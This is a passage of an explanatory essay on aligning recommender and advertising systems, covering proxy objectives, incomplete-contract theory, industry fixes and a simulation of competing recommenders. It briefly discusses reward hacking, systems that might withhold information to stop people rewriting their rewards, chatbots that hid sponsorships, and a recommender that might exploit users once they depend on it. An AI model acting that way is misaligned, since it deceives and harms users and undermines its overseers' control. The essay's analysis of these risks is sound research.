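| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the recommender does good, because revenue and engagement quality start low and raising them does little harm. After the second row, it does more harm than good. The last step raises the objective by 1% and lowers the total value by almost 12%.

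Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every feature omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that, under three conditions, the person becomes worse off without limit, whichever features the objective includes. First, the person must always want more of every feature. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person, as can happen when each further gain in a feature is worth less or costs more. Third, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low.

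The recommender example fits the model's assumptions only while all four features are above zero. A very negative value has a large square, so it uses up attention instead of freeing it. The total therefore stops falling at about 14 with this objective.

Ad systems also fit the theorem's assumptions only in part. Attention is limited, but revenue and well-being don't always compete, since an ad for a good insole can raise both. An agent that chooses among the three example ads can do at most 9 cents of harm per display. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect harm to values left out of the objective, but no estimate of how much. Adding a survey score to the objective helps only with what the survey measures, so if it measures only mood, the agent can still run down users' savings.

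One remedy in the paper is to make the robot leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what to protect. The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. In the example, a designer who can include only two features at a time would start with revenue and engagement quality, because a little attention adds the most value there, and then stop the recommender at the second row, where all four features matter equally.

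Revising the objective works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. Ad systems can easily violate the second condition. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads, while the app store's algorithm used three days of data to decide how many ads to show.

An objective can also fail by rewarding something that is only a step towards the goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step forever. App installs have a similar weakness as a measure, because an install is only a step towards having a useful app.

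### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers see a similar problem in contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts to the reward functions used to train AI. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every case, because drafting is costly, because courts can't verify some facts, or because they plan to renegotiate later. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. The paper calls misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

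A complete contract for a language model would have to give the right reward to every possible answer to every possible input. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this infeasible and considers the theory's implications for language models underexplored.

Economists have shown that teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better, even though it gives them less reason to raise scores. The same reasoning applies to ads. An operator that can measure revenue precisely but can hardly measure well-being may serve users better by weakening the agent's reward for revenue. A chatbot that writes its answers without any reward from ads is like a teacher on a fixed salary.

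Economists also suggest "selling the firm to the agent", so that the agent bears the consequences of its decisions. For Facebook's feed, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say this would mean rewarding the algorithm for the broad set of things users and advertisers, and therefore Facebook, care about. But this reward would still give the algorithm little incentive to protect a borrower from a ruinous ad, because Facebook's owners don't bear his loss.

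The paper's main proposal comes from law. A worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in her path even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They prefer this to a fixed list of norms because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody will blame the worker for breaking the vase.

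Claude Opus 4.5 behaved a little like the worker when it almost never recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. But norms may protect people less well in advertising than in the vase example. Many communities tolerate a lot of pressure from sellers. They also can't condemn ads they don't see, and often only one person sees a personalised ad.

### How companies have changed their recommenders

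Companies have mostly filled the gaps one at a time. Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues described a common procedure in a 2021 paper. The company notices a problem, such as clickbait, and defines it. It then collects labelled examples and trains a model to recognise more of them. Finally, it adjusts the recommender, for instance by adding the model's output to the training objective, favouring new versions that reduce the problem, or removing or demoting individual items.

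Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained models to detect clickbait using examples that people had labelled, which worked better than rules based only on simple measures such as reading time. The *New York Times* used a model that detects "toxic" language to sort readers' comments before staff reviewed them, although such models can show racial and gender bias. Spotify has defined a playlist as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. Researchers at Telefónica, a telecommunications company, found that a health app improved users' well-being when it matched its suggestions to their personalities, for example by suggesting social activities to extroverts.

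Stray and colleagues object that this procedure is reactive and takes months or years for each problem. It also favours problems that designers notice in their own lives, and few designers of ad systems are likely to depend on payday loans. Ads pose another difficulty because a label describes the ad, not the person who sees it, and a loan that helps one person can ruin another.

The paper proposes four directions:

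- **Better measures.** Companies could borrow measures of well-being from public policy, which combine people's own reports with statistics, and agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender.
- **Participation.** Users and others affected could help to design the system. For a volunteer food delivery service, researchers had drivers, donors, recipients and staff build models of their own preferences. These models then voted by ranking the options. The researchers reported that the food was better distributed and that participants found the process fairer.
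- **Learning through interaction.** A recommender could keep learning what users value from an ongoing exchange with them, instead of relying on a fixed set of labelled examples.
- **Considered judgement.** Companies could ask people to evaluate their use after reflection, as in the regret test.

Work since then has been uneven. Surveys about single items are common, but they mostly record immediate reactions. ShareChat's engineers added a satisfaction score but tuned it to predict return visits. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for preference shifts is closer to considered judgement, but they tested it only on simulated users. For advertising, participation is still mostly at the proposal stage, as with Hitzig's board that would include users' representatives. Learning through interaction requires effort from users, and only a small fraction of Netflix users rate what they watch, according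 to comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post.

### Competition between simulated recommenders

If users could easily switch, they might leave a bad recommender for a better one. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) tested this idea in a simulated social network. Each user either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, and two defectors gain nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. A user connected to a defector may ask for a new contact, and the recommender suggests one.

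Carvalho measured engagement by the number of times users changed contacts, and the good of society by the number of cooperators at the end. These goals conflict because only users with defecting neighbours want new contacts. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally left few cooperators, although in a network of 30 users about half still cooperated.

For the competition, Carvalho used networks of 1,000 users, which were too large for training, and so replaced the trained recommenders with simple rules. The "aligned" rule suggested cooperators at random, and the "engagement" rule suggested any users at random. When everyone used the aligned rule, 52% of users ended up cooperating, compared with 6% under the engagement rule. Carvalho then gave the aligned rule to 10% of users and the engagement rule to the rest, and let users adopt the recommender of a neighbour who was doing better.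 The aligned rule spread to about 56% of users, and 47% of users ended up cooperating.

This is encouraging, but a rule that suggests people at random is a weak stand-in for a system trained to hold attention. Carvalho suspects that a trained recommender might treat users well until most of them had joined and then exploit them, but did not test this. The simulation also contains no ads, and users can imitate a better-off neighbour without knowing why they are better off. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competing platforms still show naive users too many ads. Competition probably works best against harms that people can see and trace to the service.

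### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that chooses ads can only pick from a stock of approved ads or leave a space empty, and it can't stop its operator from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss more capable systems that might withhold information to keep people from rewriting the systems' rewards. Researchers get little practice with that problem by working on banner ads. Chatbots that sell are a closer comparison, since they can write almost anything, and some hid sponsorships without being told to.

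Advertising is also unusually easy to measure. The operator knows what each display earned. It also makes millions of similar decisions, most with small effects, so it can compare large random groups. If a government used an AI system to decide whether to close a nuclear plant, it would have no holdout group, and a mistake could be impossible to undo.

The conflict of interest in advertising is also known in advance, so an auditor looking for bias in a shopping assistant can start with its advertisers. If a medical AI system gives bad advice because of a flaw in its training, the auditor has no payments to trace. But the medical system's developer gains nothing from the flaw and has every reason to fix it, whereas an operator that shows ads may lose money by protecting its users.

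Vendrov and Nixon worried that success with recommenders could create false confidence. If recommenders became reliable and considerate, people might trust AI with more important decisions, even if the methods that made recommenders safe failed on more capable systems.
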